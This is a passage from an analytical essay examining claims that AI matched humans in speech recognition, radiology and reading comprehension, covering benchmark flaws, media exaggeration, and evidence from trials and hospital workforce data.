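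IBM also found a flaw in the test. Of the 40 Switchboard speakers, 36 also appeared in the recordings that researchers used to train their systems, some of them in as many as eight conversations, so a system could have learned their voices in advance. This is a form of contamination, although the test conversations themselves were new. By contrast, only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours of speech in IBM's training data came from CallHome, so IBM's systems faced a distribution shift between the Switchboard and CallHome halves of the test.

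Stolcke and Droppo checked whether familiar voices had helped Microsoft's system, as IBM suspected. The system's average error rate was 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This is good evidence against the idea that familiar voices explained most of the system's success. With only four new speakers, though, the comparison cannot rule out a benefit of half a point, which was enough to decide who was ahead on Switchboard.

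### Microsoft's reply

In August 2017 Microsoft announced that an improved system had reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to the best of IBM's transcribers. Less than a year after Microsoft first claimed parity, the claim now held on Switchboard against careful transcribers as well as routine ones. The announcement did not mention CallHome, but it listed remaining problems, including noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data.

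The journal version of the original paper was worded more cautiously. Its title changed from *Achieving Human Parity* to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. The abstract described the human baseline as one for "commercial bulk transcription" and said that systems with enough matched training data were "approximating human parity".

Stolcke and Droppo also found that the machine made mostly the same kinds of mistakes as people. Both the system and the transcribers tended to miss or confuse short words such as "it", "and" and "is", and speakers who were hard for one were usually hard for the other (the correlation was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome). The kind of mistake matters when other software acts on the transcript, because an odd mistake can do more damage than a familiar one.

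The main exception was that the system often confused "uh" with "uh-huh". People rarely do, because they say "uh" when they want to keep talking and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to go on. These confusions added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. The system also did very badly when a second person joined in on one end of a CallHome call, since it assumed one speaker per line. For two such speakers its error rates were 37.5% and 64.7%.

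Stolcke and Droppo then asked attendees at a speech technology conference to tell human transcripts from machine ones. Each attendee saw the reference text for an utterance with both transcripts, and guessed which transcript was the machine's. They were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. The game was informal, and a technical fault kept attendees from hearing the audio. The result is reasonable evidence that human and machine errors looked alike in writing, but a listener might have found some of them much less excusable.

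### Call centres, accents and ordinary speech

Customers do not usually get the system that set the record. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three leading commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations and found error rates of 16.5%, 17.9% and 19.2%. Individual results ranged from 13.7%, on one type of insurance call, to 23.3%, on calls to telecommunications companies. They thought the hardest calls contained more dates, prices, places and product names, which are often the words a business most needs.

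They also ran the same three products on the old benchmarks, where error rates were 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard and 15.9% to 18.6% on CallHome, about twice the best published results. The rates were higher partly because researchers normally give a system speech already cut into utterances, while these products received five-minute stretches of audio and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also tend to use a model of word sequences built from similar conversations, but a commercial product has to handle any subject.

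The products did about as badly on CallHome as on the call-centre recordings. CallHome was therefore a fairly good guide to their performance in actual use, while Switchboard, the benchmark behind the headlines, made them look much more accurate than they were. The study gives no human error rate for the call-centre recordings, so it does not show whether people would have done better. For legal reasons the researchers could not release those recordings or name the products, so other teams cannot check the figures.

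An average can also hide large differences between speakers. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) documented such differences in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, and McGuire lists their paper among studies from 1999 to 2024 that found higher error rates for accented speech. *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, concluded that parity did not appear to hold in real applications, especially for people speaking a second language.

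More recent systems do better with accents. McGuire tested five of them on speakers whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The lowest error rate was 5.4% on sentences read aloud and 6.3% on stories told freely. (These figures use a slightly different formula, which adds insertions to the denominator, so the rate can never exceed 100%.) The recordings came from a laboratory, where conditions are easier than on a telephone.

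McGuire describes the results for read speech as approaching human accuracy and takes 5.8% as the lowest human error rate, based on Microsoft's 2016 study and an earlier one on read speech. McGuire leaves out IBM's 5.1%, and none of these human scores came from the recordings McGuire used. As with ImageNet, an early human baseline has stayed in use after other researchers measured a better one.

In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (November 2026), Wormald and Harrington tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each spoke for about five minutes in a quiet room, with a microphone worn at the neck. The error rate averaged 9.9%, but ranged from 3.1% for the clearest speaker to 32.4% for a man called Matthew in the study. Matthew spoke fast, articulated loosely and often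 broke off in the middle of a word. None of these habits alone predicted errors across the group, and the system made far fewer errors with another man who had about as many broken and repeated words.

These rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting the system's own output, and a reviewer can easily accept a plausible wrong word. Even so, nine of the 13 speakers had error rates of about 6% to 8.5%, close to the 6.8% to 7.8% that IBM's transcribers achieved on CallHome. The recordings are too different for a strict comparison, but the rates suggest that current systems are about as accurate as careful people for many speakers in casual conversation when the audio is good. It is hard to say whether this is true for a speaker like Matthew, because nobody measured how accurately a careful person would transcribe his recording.

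Word error rate is also a poor measure of invented text. If a system added a fluent ten-word sentence that nobody had spoken, its error rate on the Switchboard test would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. In a medical record or a witness statement, that sentence could matter more than all the missing "uhs" and "ands". Anyone choosing a system for such work needs a separate count of invented passages and a measure of how bad the worst transcripts are, as well as the average.

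### How the claim spread

Microsoft opened its announcement, *Historic Achievement*, by saying that the technology recognised the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". It gave the Switchboard result but left out CallHome, where the same professionals had got about one word in nine wrong. Further down, it warned that the team still had work to do on background noise, groups of speakers, and differences in age and accent. It also said that recognising words was not the same as understanding them.

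Coverage of the result soon omitted some of these limits. The Next Web's *Microsoft's speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) opened by saying that robots were "just as good at transcribing speech as humans". In January 2017 the World Economic Forum's *This computer isn't perfect. So it understands speech as well as you* described recognition as understanding. Its first sentence said that software could "understand language as accurately as humans", although it still struggled with context. Later paragraphs included Microsoft's warnings about noise and meaning, which showed that the headline was wrong.

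The first AI Index, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), handled such comparisons more carefully, listing areas in which machines had moved towards or past human performance and discussing why the comparison was difficult. The news site Tech Monitor reported the Index's speech figure as 95% accuracy on telephone calls, "neck-and-neck with human ability". By then this was a fair description of results on Switchboard, but not on telephone calls in general.

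Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on November 30, 2016, six weeks after the announcement. This was the best opportunity to put the claim before legislators, but his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), did not include it. He wrote only that neural networks were making services such as speech recognition more accurate, and mentioned live translation in Skype. He also cautioned that famous achievements gave a false impression of sudden jumps, when most progress came through steady improvements.

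There is no documented case of a legislature, court, health service or government agency basing a decision on the parity result, and the evidence that it influenced policy is much weaker than for ImageNet. Public bodies are interested in automatic transcription. Wormald and Harrington point to its growing use in healthcare and policing, and cite an evaluation of a pilot in which Hertfordshire police used AI to help produce witness statements. But this interest does not show that the 2016 claim persuaded anyone to adopt the technology.

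### Captions for people with hearing loss

The clearest government decision about the accuracy of speech recognition came from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees a telephone service that captions calls for people with hearing loss. Traditionally, a communications assistant listened to the call, repeated the other person's words into speech recognition software trained on the assistant's voice, and could correct some of the errors. A public fund paid for each minute, and use grew from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017.

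In June 2018 the FCC ruled that the fund could pay for captions produced entirely by machine. According to the official summary in the Federal Register (2018), better accuracy, together with speed and privacy, had made automatic recognition "a viable alternative" to human assistants. Automatic captioning would also cost much less and keep working if bad weather closed a call centre. The summary named no benchmark and did not mention Microsoft or human parity. The FCC did not require anyone to use automatic captions, and before companies could receive money, they had to show that their service would meet the FCC's minimum standards.

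This was trigger use of a claim about accuracy, but the evidence was closer to the job of captioning calls than a Switchboard score would have been. The magazine article *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* says that the ruling relied on a study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Switchboard would have been a poor basis for the decision. Part of Microsoft's record system processed each utterance backwards, so it had to wait until the speaker had finished, while captions have to appear during the call. The human standard was also different, because IBM's transcribers listened four times, which an assistant repeating a live conversation cannot do.

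The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), which campaigns for users of captioned telephones, also criticised the FCC's evidence, saying in a filing that the studies "did not mimic real-world calls" and could not establish that automatic captions were good enough. FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel had objected in June 2018 that the approach put the cart before the horse, as The Hearing Review's *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning* (2018) reported. The objection about real calls is serious, because the commercial systems in the study by Szymański and colleagues did much worse on call-centre recordings than on Switchboard. But those figures do not show whether users were better off with an assistant, whose captions also contained errors and arrived later.

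In May 2020, the FCC went ahead and gave conditional approval to a company that used no assistants, according to the agency's *MachineGenius Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020). In a letter defending its policy, the FCC said that fully automatic captions could improve speed, accuracy, reliability and privacy. Four years later, MITRE's *Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024) still recommended research to establish how good captions need to be.

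## Radiology: from test scores to workforce advice

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind ImageNet's winning systems, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already", as a trainee radiologist recalled in The New Republic in 2024.

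The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton's expertise covered the prediction that software would soon read medical images better than doctors. The advice followed only if several other assumptions held, most of them outside his field: that reading images was nearly all radiologists did, that the number of scans would not grow much, and that hospitals, insurers and regulators would accept diagnoses no doctor had checked. Gans remembers finding the argument compelling and says that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

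The length of radiology training made the advice even riskier. An American medical graduate needs a preliminary year, four years of radiology and one or two years of further specialisation, so someone who started in 2016 would have finished in 2022 or 2023. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees and the machines had not been ready in time, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in about 2022, and restarting it would have taken another six years.

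### A cancer study in the White House report

In October 2016, in the same White House report that cited ImageNet, the National Science and Technology Council used an example "in radiology" to show that people and machines can do better together than either does alone. An AI system that looked for cancer in images of lymph node cells had an error rate of 7.5 percent, and a human pathologist had an error rate of 3.5 percent. Together they had an error rate of 0.5 percent, which was 85 percent lower than the pathologist's.

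The study was about pathology, not radiology. In *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016) described their winning entry in the Camelyon16 contest. The task was to examine microscope slides of lymph node tissue for breast cancer that had spread there. The contest supplied 270 slides for training and 130 for testing, and the organisers had one pathologist examine the test slides for comparison.

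The percentages were not error rates either. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). They reported 0.925 for the system, 0.966 for the pathologist and 0.995 for the two combined. They subtracted the last two scores from 1 and called the results, 3.4% and 0.5%, error rates. The Council repeated the mistake and apparently did the same with the system's score to get 7.5%.

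An ROC curve shows how many cancers a reader catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at each cut-off for calling a slide cancerous. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen slide with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. One minus the AUC is therefore the share of such pairs that the reader puts in the wrong order. An error rate is the share of individual slides that the reader gets wrong, which depends on the cut-off and on how many of the slides contain cancer.

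One minus the AUC can differ widely from the error rate. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, which summarises the full contest, the final test set had 49 slides with cancer and 80 without. That makes 3,920 pairs of one cancer slide and one healthy slide. Suppose a system ranks four of the cancer slides below all the healthy ones and the other 45 above them. It gets 320 pairs wrong, so one minus the AUC is 8.2%. With a well-placed cut-off, it misclassifies only four slides, an error rate of 3.1%. A second system might rank every pair correctly, for an AUC of 1, but have such a high cut-off that it misses 24 of the cancer slides, which would give an error rate of 18.6%.

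The Council's conclusion about teamwork was still reasonable. The pathologist alone did better than the system alone, and Wang and colleagues found that the two made largely different mistakes, which is why combining their answers helped. However, the combined score came from merging two sets of answers. Nobody had watched a pathologist use the software, and a doctor may ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice.

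The human lead on this test was also short-lived. By the end of the contest, in November 2016, the best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994, almost the same as the human–machine combination in the White House report. The size of its lead over pathologists depended heavily on how much time they had. Pathologists without a time limit scored 0.966, while those with one scored 0.810. The best of the 11 with a time limit reached 0.884, according to *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*.

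### Four radiologists and 420 X-rays

The best-known claim about radiology itself came in November 2017, when a Stanford group reported in *CheXNet* that their system could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists" (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). They took a neural network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For the human baseline, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 of the X-rays.

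The group compared them by *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia) with recall (the share of pneumonia cases that the reader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 40 X-rays show pneumonia and a reader flags 50, of which 20 are correct, precision is 40%, recall is 50%, and their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.44. CheXNet scored 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387, so one of them scored higher than CheXNet. The 95% confidence interval for CheXNet's lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, just excluding zero. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of X-rays but not in the choice of radiologists.

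All these scores are low. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) attributes this to how ambiguous pneumonia is on an X-ray. The test also had no independent answer key. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against each of the other four, treating that reader's labels as the truth, and averaged the results. They compared CheXNet with four radiologists, and each radiologist with three colleagues and CheXNet.

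Grading doctors partly against the machine looks unfair to the doctors, but it raised their scores. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever of them supplies the truth. Of the 16 comparisons behind the radiologists' average, four are therefore the machine's own comparisons, which average 0.435. The other 12, between radiologists, must then average about 0.37:

(12 × 0.371 + 4 × 0.435) / 16 ≈ 0.387

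The radiologists agreed with CheXNet more than with one another, but this does not show that CheXNet was more accurate. A reader whose opinions are close to the middle of a group will agree well with everyone in it, even on cases the whole group gets wrong. CheXNet was trained on many doctors' reports, so it may have been the most typical reader of the five.

The radiologists also lacked information they normally use, since they saw only the frontal view and had no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They noted that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and that a history of fever and cough would lead a doctor to call an abnormality pneumonia instead of using a vaguer term. The test was a fair comparison of image reading because the model and the radiologists worked under the same conditions, but the missing information makes it a weak guide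 to how accurately radiologists diagnose pneumonia at work.

### What the labels meant

Radiologists soon examined the claim. *Will the computer see you now?*, by Gichoya and Borstelmann, reported that an online journal club on the paper in January 2018 attracted 347 registrations. One of the most persistent critics was Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who studied the data behind the system.

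Software, rather than doctors, labelled the ChestX-ray14 images by searching the original written reports for the names of diseases. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, looked at 50 images from each category. Of those labelled as pneumonia, only 60% could plausibly show it under a lenient rule, and 50% under a rule closer to clinical practice. Of those labelled as emphysema, a lung disease, 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. Of the images of collapsed lungs, 80% showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. A system could do well on that category by looking for tubes, and would then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

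One reviewer's opinion is an imperfect standard, especially for a disease on which radiologists disagree so much. The labelling errors also did not inflate CheXNet's score against the four radiologists, because the radiologists had labelled the test images afresh. If anything, poor training labels made the system's task harder. The errors matter more for the paper's other main result, the best published scores on all 14 conditions in the collection. For that result, the same software produced the training and test labels, so a system could raise its score by reproducing the software's mistakes.

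A year later the Stanford group ran a better comparison. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a new system called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. The majority vote of three other radiologists, all chest specialists, determined the correct answers. On pneumonia, the system's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, not a significant difference. Across the 14 conditions, the system was significantly better on one and worse on three. It read all 420 X-rays in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

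The result for emphysema fits Oakden-Rayner's criticism. CheXNet had an AUC of 0.937 on labels from the software. On labels from specialists, CheXNeXt had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.911 for the radiologists. The systems and test images were different, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. But a system trained on "emphysema" images that mostly show air under the skin would probably do badly at recognising the lung disease.

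### X-rays from other hospitals

Both Stanford tests used images from one institution. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The AUCs were as follows:

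| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The first two versions did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own, an example of distribution shift. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a moderate drop.

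The third version had the most misleading score. On a test set that pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, its AUC was 0.931, far higher than at either place separately. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A system could therefore do well on the pooled test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital would score an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from both places.

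The researchers then tested this explanation by constructing training sets with different rates of pneumonia at the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the system did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the system's score on the pooled test rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve.

The score of 0.815 was the best that any of the three versions achieved in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 does not by itself show that the system failed in a new hospital. Training on images from two hospitals probably helped, and the 0.931 was mostly an artefact of the pooled test. A hospital that bought the system because of the higher score would still have been disappointed.

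Weak designs were common in this kind of research. In 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed studies that compared AI with clinicians and judged 58 of 81 to be at high risk of bias, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Detection in Medical Imaging*. The results of such studies may still be correct, and any bias may favour either the AI or the clinicians. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* reports that most studies in the field were not randomised and did not follow reporting standards, which made their conclusions hard to evaluate. A review by Liu and colleagues also found that testing on data from the same source overestimated the accuracy of both software and health professionals, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology*.

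Studies can compare AI with larger groups of people where a health service already tests its staff. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) compared commercial software with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. They also considered whether a reader had marked the cancer itself, since a reader can correctly say that a breast contains cancer but mark the wrong spot.

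### A trial with 106,000 women

The strongest evidence for AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

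Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. Standard screening used two radiologist readings per mammogram, and the AI-supported design kept at least one, so the workload could have fallen by at most 50%. Countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, such as the United States, have no second reading to remove.

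The main question was whether the AI group would have more *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include cancers that screening missed. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, or roughly 82 cases against 93.

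The researchers had decided to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI support met that criterion, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. AusDoc's headline nevertheless announced a 12% cut, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial did show that AI support cut radiologists' reading by almost half without letting noticeably more cancers through, which is an important result.

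Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. The share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening, about 338 in the AI group against 262 in the standard group, based on the reported rates. Finding a cancer early often helps the patient, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women.

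MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results when AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* covered its final findings. It tested a workflow in which software determines how much human attention each image gets, not software that reads alone. According to AJMC, Gommers suggested that the time saved could let radiologists concentrate on other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times.

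### Radiologists ten years later

American hospitals did not take Hinton's advice. In 2025 they offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the health economist Christoph Herpfer says the number of practising US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

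The Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, along with over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. One of its tools measures kidney volume and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per image, as The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* reported. A famous clinic can grow by attracting patients and staff from elsewhere, so the national figure of 10% is a better guide to the profession.

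The prediction may still have discouraged some people from entering radiology. The trainee who wrote in The New Republic was in college in 2016 and knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such forecasts. In 2024, medical students were still asking the trainees whether they expected to have jobs in ten years. This evidence is anecdotal, and the record number of training places does not show whether the forecasts deterred students, because it counts the posts hospitals offered and not the students who decided against applying.

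Demand for radiologists has continued partly because they do much more than read images. Diagnosis takes about a third of their time, according to Mousa. They also supervise scans, choose how to carry them out, advise other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures. The number of scans has also kept rising as the population has aged and more people have gained health insurance. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper.

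A rough calculation shows how much these two facts matter. Suppose machines had taken over all diagnosis between 2018 and 2025. Two thirds of the work would have remained, and if it had grown by 25% along with the caseload, it would have come to 83% of the 2018 total, so hospitals would have needed about a sixth fewer radiologists. But if a career lasts 30 years, nearly a quarter of the 2018 workforce would have retired in those seven years, so hospitals would still have needed some trainees.

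Other explanations involve rules and responsibility. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. It is unclear who would be liable if software working alone missed a cancer. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one fault could harm many patients at once. A company that retrains an approved model must also get it approved again.

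The software was also limited. Mousa wrote in 2025 that most models looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Only this explanation counts against Hinton's prediction about reading images. The others would have kept radiologists employed even if he had been exactly right, so the employment figures are strong evidence against the advice but only weak evidence about the prediction.

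Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, and argues that their good fortune should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But radiologists have protections in law and payment rules that most workers lack, and demand for scans was growing anyway. Their experience is more useful as a warning against treating one task as a whole job.

### Early or wrong?

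In 2023 Hinton gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to the article in The New Republic. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed, and said that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

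The prediction was arguably early rather than wrong. By the end of 2016, software had beaten pathologists working under time pressure at reading cancer slides. Two years later, there was no statistically significant difference between software and radiologists in performance on 10 of 14 chest conditions, and in the MASAI trial software safely decided which mammograms needed only one reader. All of these systems are now several years old, and AI has improved rapidly since. Payment and approval rules also delay the use of new software, so the number of radiologists would be slow to change even if software read images better than they do.

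The ten years Hinton gave for his prediction ran out in 2026. By then, software had matched or beaten doctors on particular findings, but none of the studies showing this had tested it on the full range of images a radiologist reads. A prediction with no deadline could still come true after almost any delay, but his advice to stop training radiologists in 2016 depended on the timing, because patients needed those radiologists from 2022 onwards.

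Students choosing a specialty now face a harder question under the revised date. A medical graduate who starts radiology training in the United States in 2026 will finish in 2032 or 2033. If Hinton's 2023 estimate is right, machines will match radiologists at reading images between 2033 and 2038, in the first years of that graduate's career. The graduate's prospects would then depend on how much of the remaining work, such as supervising scans, performing procedures and advising other doctors, still required a radiologist.

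## Language tests and the charts that show AI passing the human line

In January 2018, two months after the CheXNet paper, the Chinese company Alibaba announced that its software had beaten people at reading. The company's news site, Alizila, reported in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* that the system gave exactly the right answer to 82.44% of the questions in a Stanford University test, against a human score of 82.304%. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, called it the milestone "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". A Microsoft system scored 82.65% on the same test that month. The news spread under headlines such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and the World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018).

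Scores like these later became lines on charts that show AI overtaking people at one skill after another, and such charts have reached governments.

### The Stanford reading test

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph supplied with the question (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" in a paragraph about rain and snow.

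The secret test set had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead of 0.136 percentage points came to 13 questions, and Microsoft's lead came to 33. By the usual formula for sampling error, either company would have needed a lead of about one percentage point for statistical significance. Fortune's story mistakenly said that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole collection, most of it training material.

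The test has two scoring rules. *Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to one in the answer key, ignoring punctuation and articles such as "the". *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words, combining precision and recall as in the CheXNet study. Suppose the key has "monsoon trough" and a reader marks "movement of the monsoon trough". The reader scores 0 on exact match. For F1, two of the reader's four words, not counting "the", are in the key, and the answer contains both of the key's words, so the score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

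Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human mistakes on SQuAD were of this kind, not real disagreements about the answer. Both companies' leads were on exact match. On F1, no system passed the human score of 91.2% until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

### Who the human readers were

The researchers calculated the human score from the answers in the key, and nobody took the test separately. At least three online workers answered each question. The researchers treated the second worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it right if it matched any of the others. A machine could match any answer in the key, including the second worker's, so it always had one more chance to be right than the human did. The researchers recommended that workers spend 24 seconds on each question and paid them $9 an hour, or about six cents an answer at that pace.

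The British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined the news reports in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). In one example, a worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. Full Fact quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

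The human score also depended on the version of the test. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced a later, harder edition, SQuAD 2.0, reports a human exact-match score of 77.0% on the first release and 82.3% on the next. That difference is nearly 40 times Alibaba's lead.

Two years later, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, measured how well careful readers can do. Three of the researchers practised on 500 questions, checked their answers against the key, and then answered about 1,000 more. They averaged 95.1% on F1, about four points above the online workers, which would also count as superhuman by Alibaba's standard.

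XLNet, the highest-scoring of the more than 100 systems that Miller and colleagues tested, also scored 95.1%. The researchers then built new tests in the same way from other kinds of text. The F1 scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Source of the text | Three practised readers | XLNet | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (original test) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| New York Times articles | 95.0 | 84.4 | 93.4 |
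| Reddit posts | 92.2 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 92.1 | 81.7 | 87.7 |

Delphi, which had trained on several collections of questions, handled the new text much better than XLNet, but was still more than four points behind the readers on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The systems did better on new Wikipedia articles than on Amazon reviews. Their scores on the new Wikipedia articles fell only slightly, and the readers' scores fell by the same amount, so years of tuning to the old test had not inflated the systems' scores.

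In the Associated Press's *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to the whole comparison. He thought a machine could not do better than people on such a test "because people are defining what's correct". He is right about people as a group, but a machine can still beat one hurried worker by giving the answer most workers would give. That is a much smaller achievement than reading better than people do.

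### One misleading sentence

Six months before the announcements, Jia and Liang (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* how easily the systems of the time could be misled. They added a final sentence to a paragraph, one that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph said that John Elway had led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

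One randomly chosen sentence of this kind cut the average F1 score of 16 systems from 75.4% to 46.6%, and people's score from 92.6% to 89.2%. When Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences and kept whichever did the most harm, the systems' average fell to 36.4% and people's score to 79.5%. The 79.5% exaggerates how much the sentences confused people, because in five attempts somebody is likely to make an unrelated mistake.

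The newer, record-breaking systems of 2018 still made errors that a careful reader would not. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft's system could not identify which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in the 2015 season. The passage gave seven for Kurt Coleman and four for Josh Norman, but the system answered Norman because it failed to rank seven above four.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

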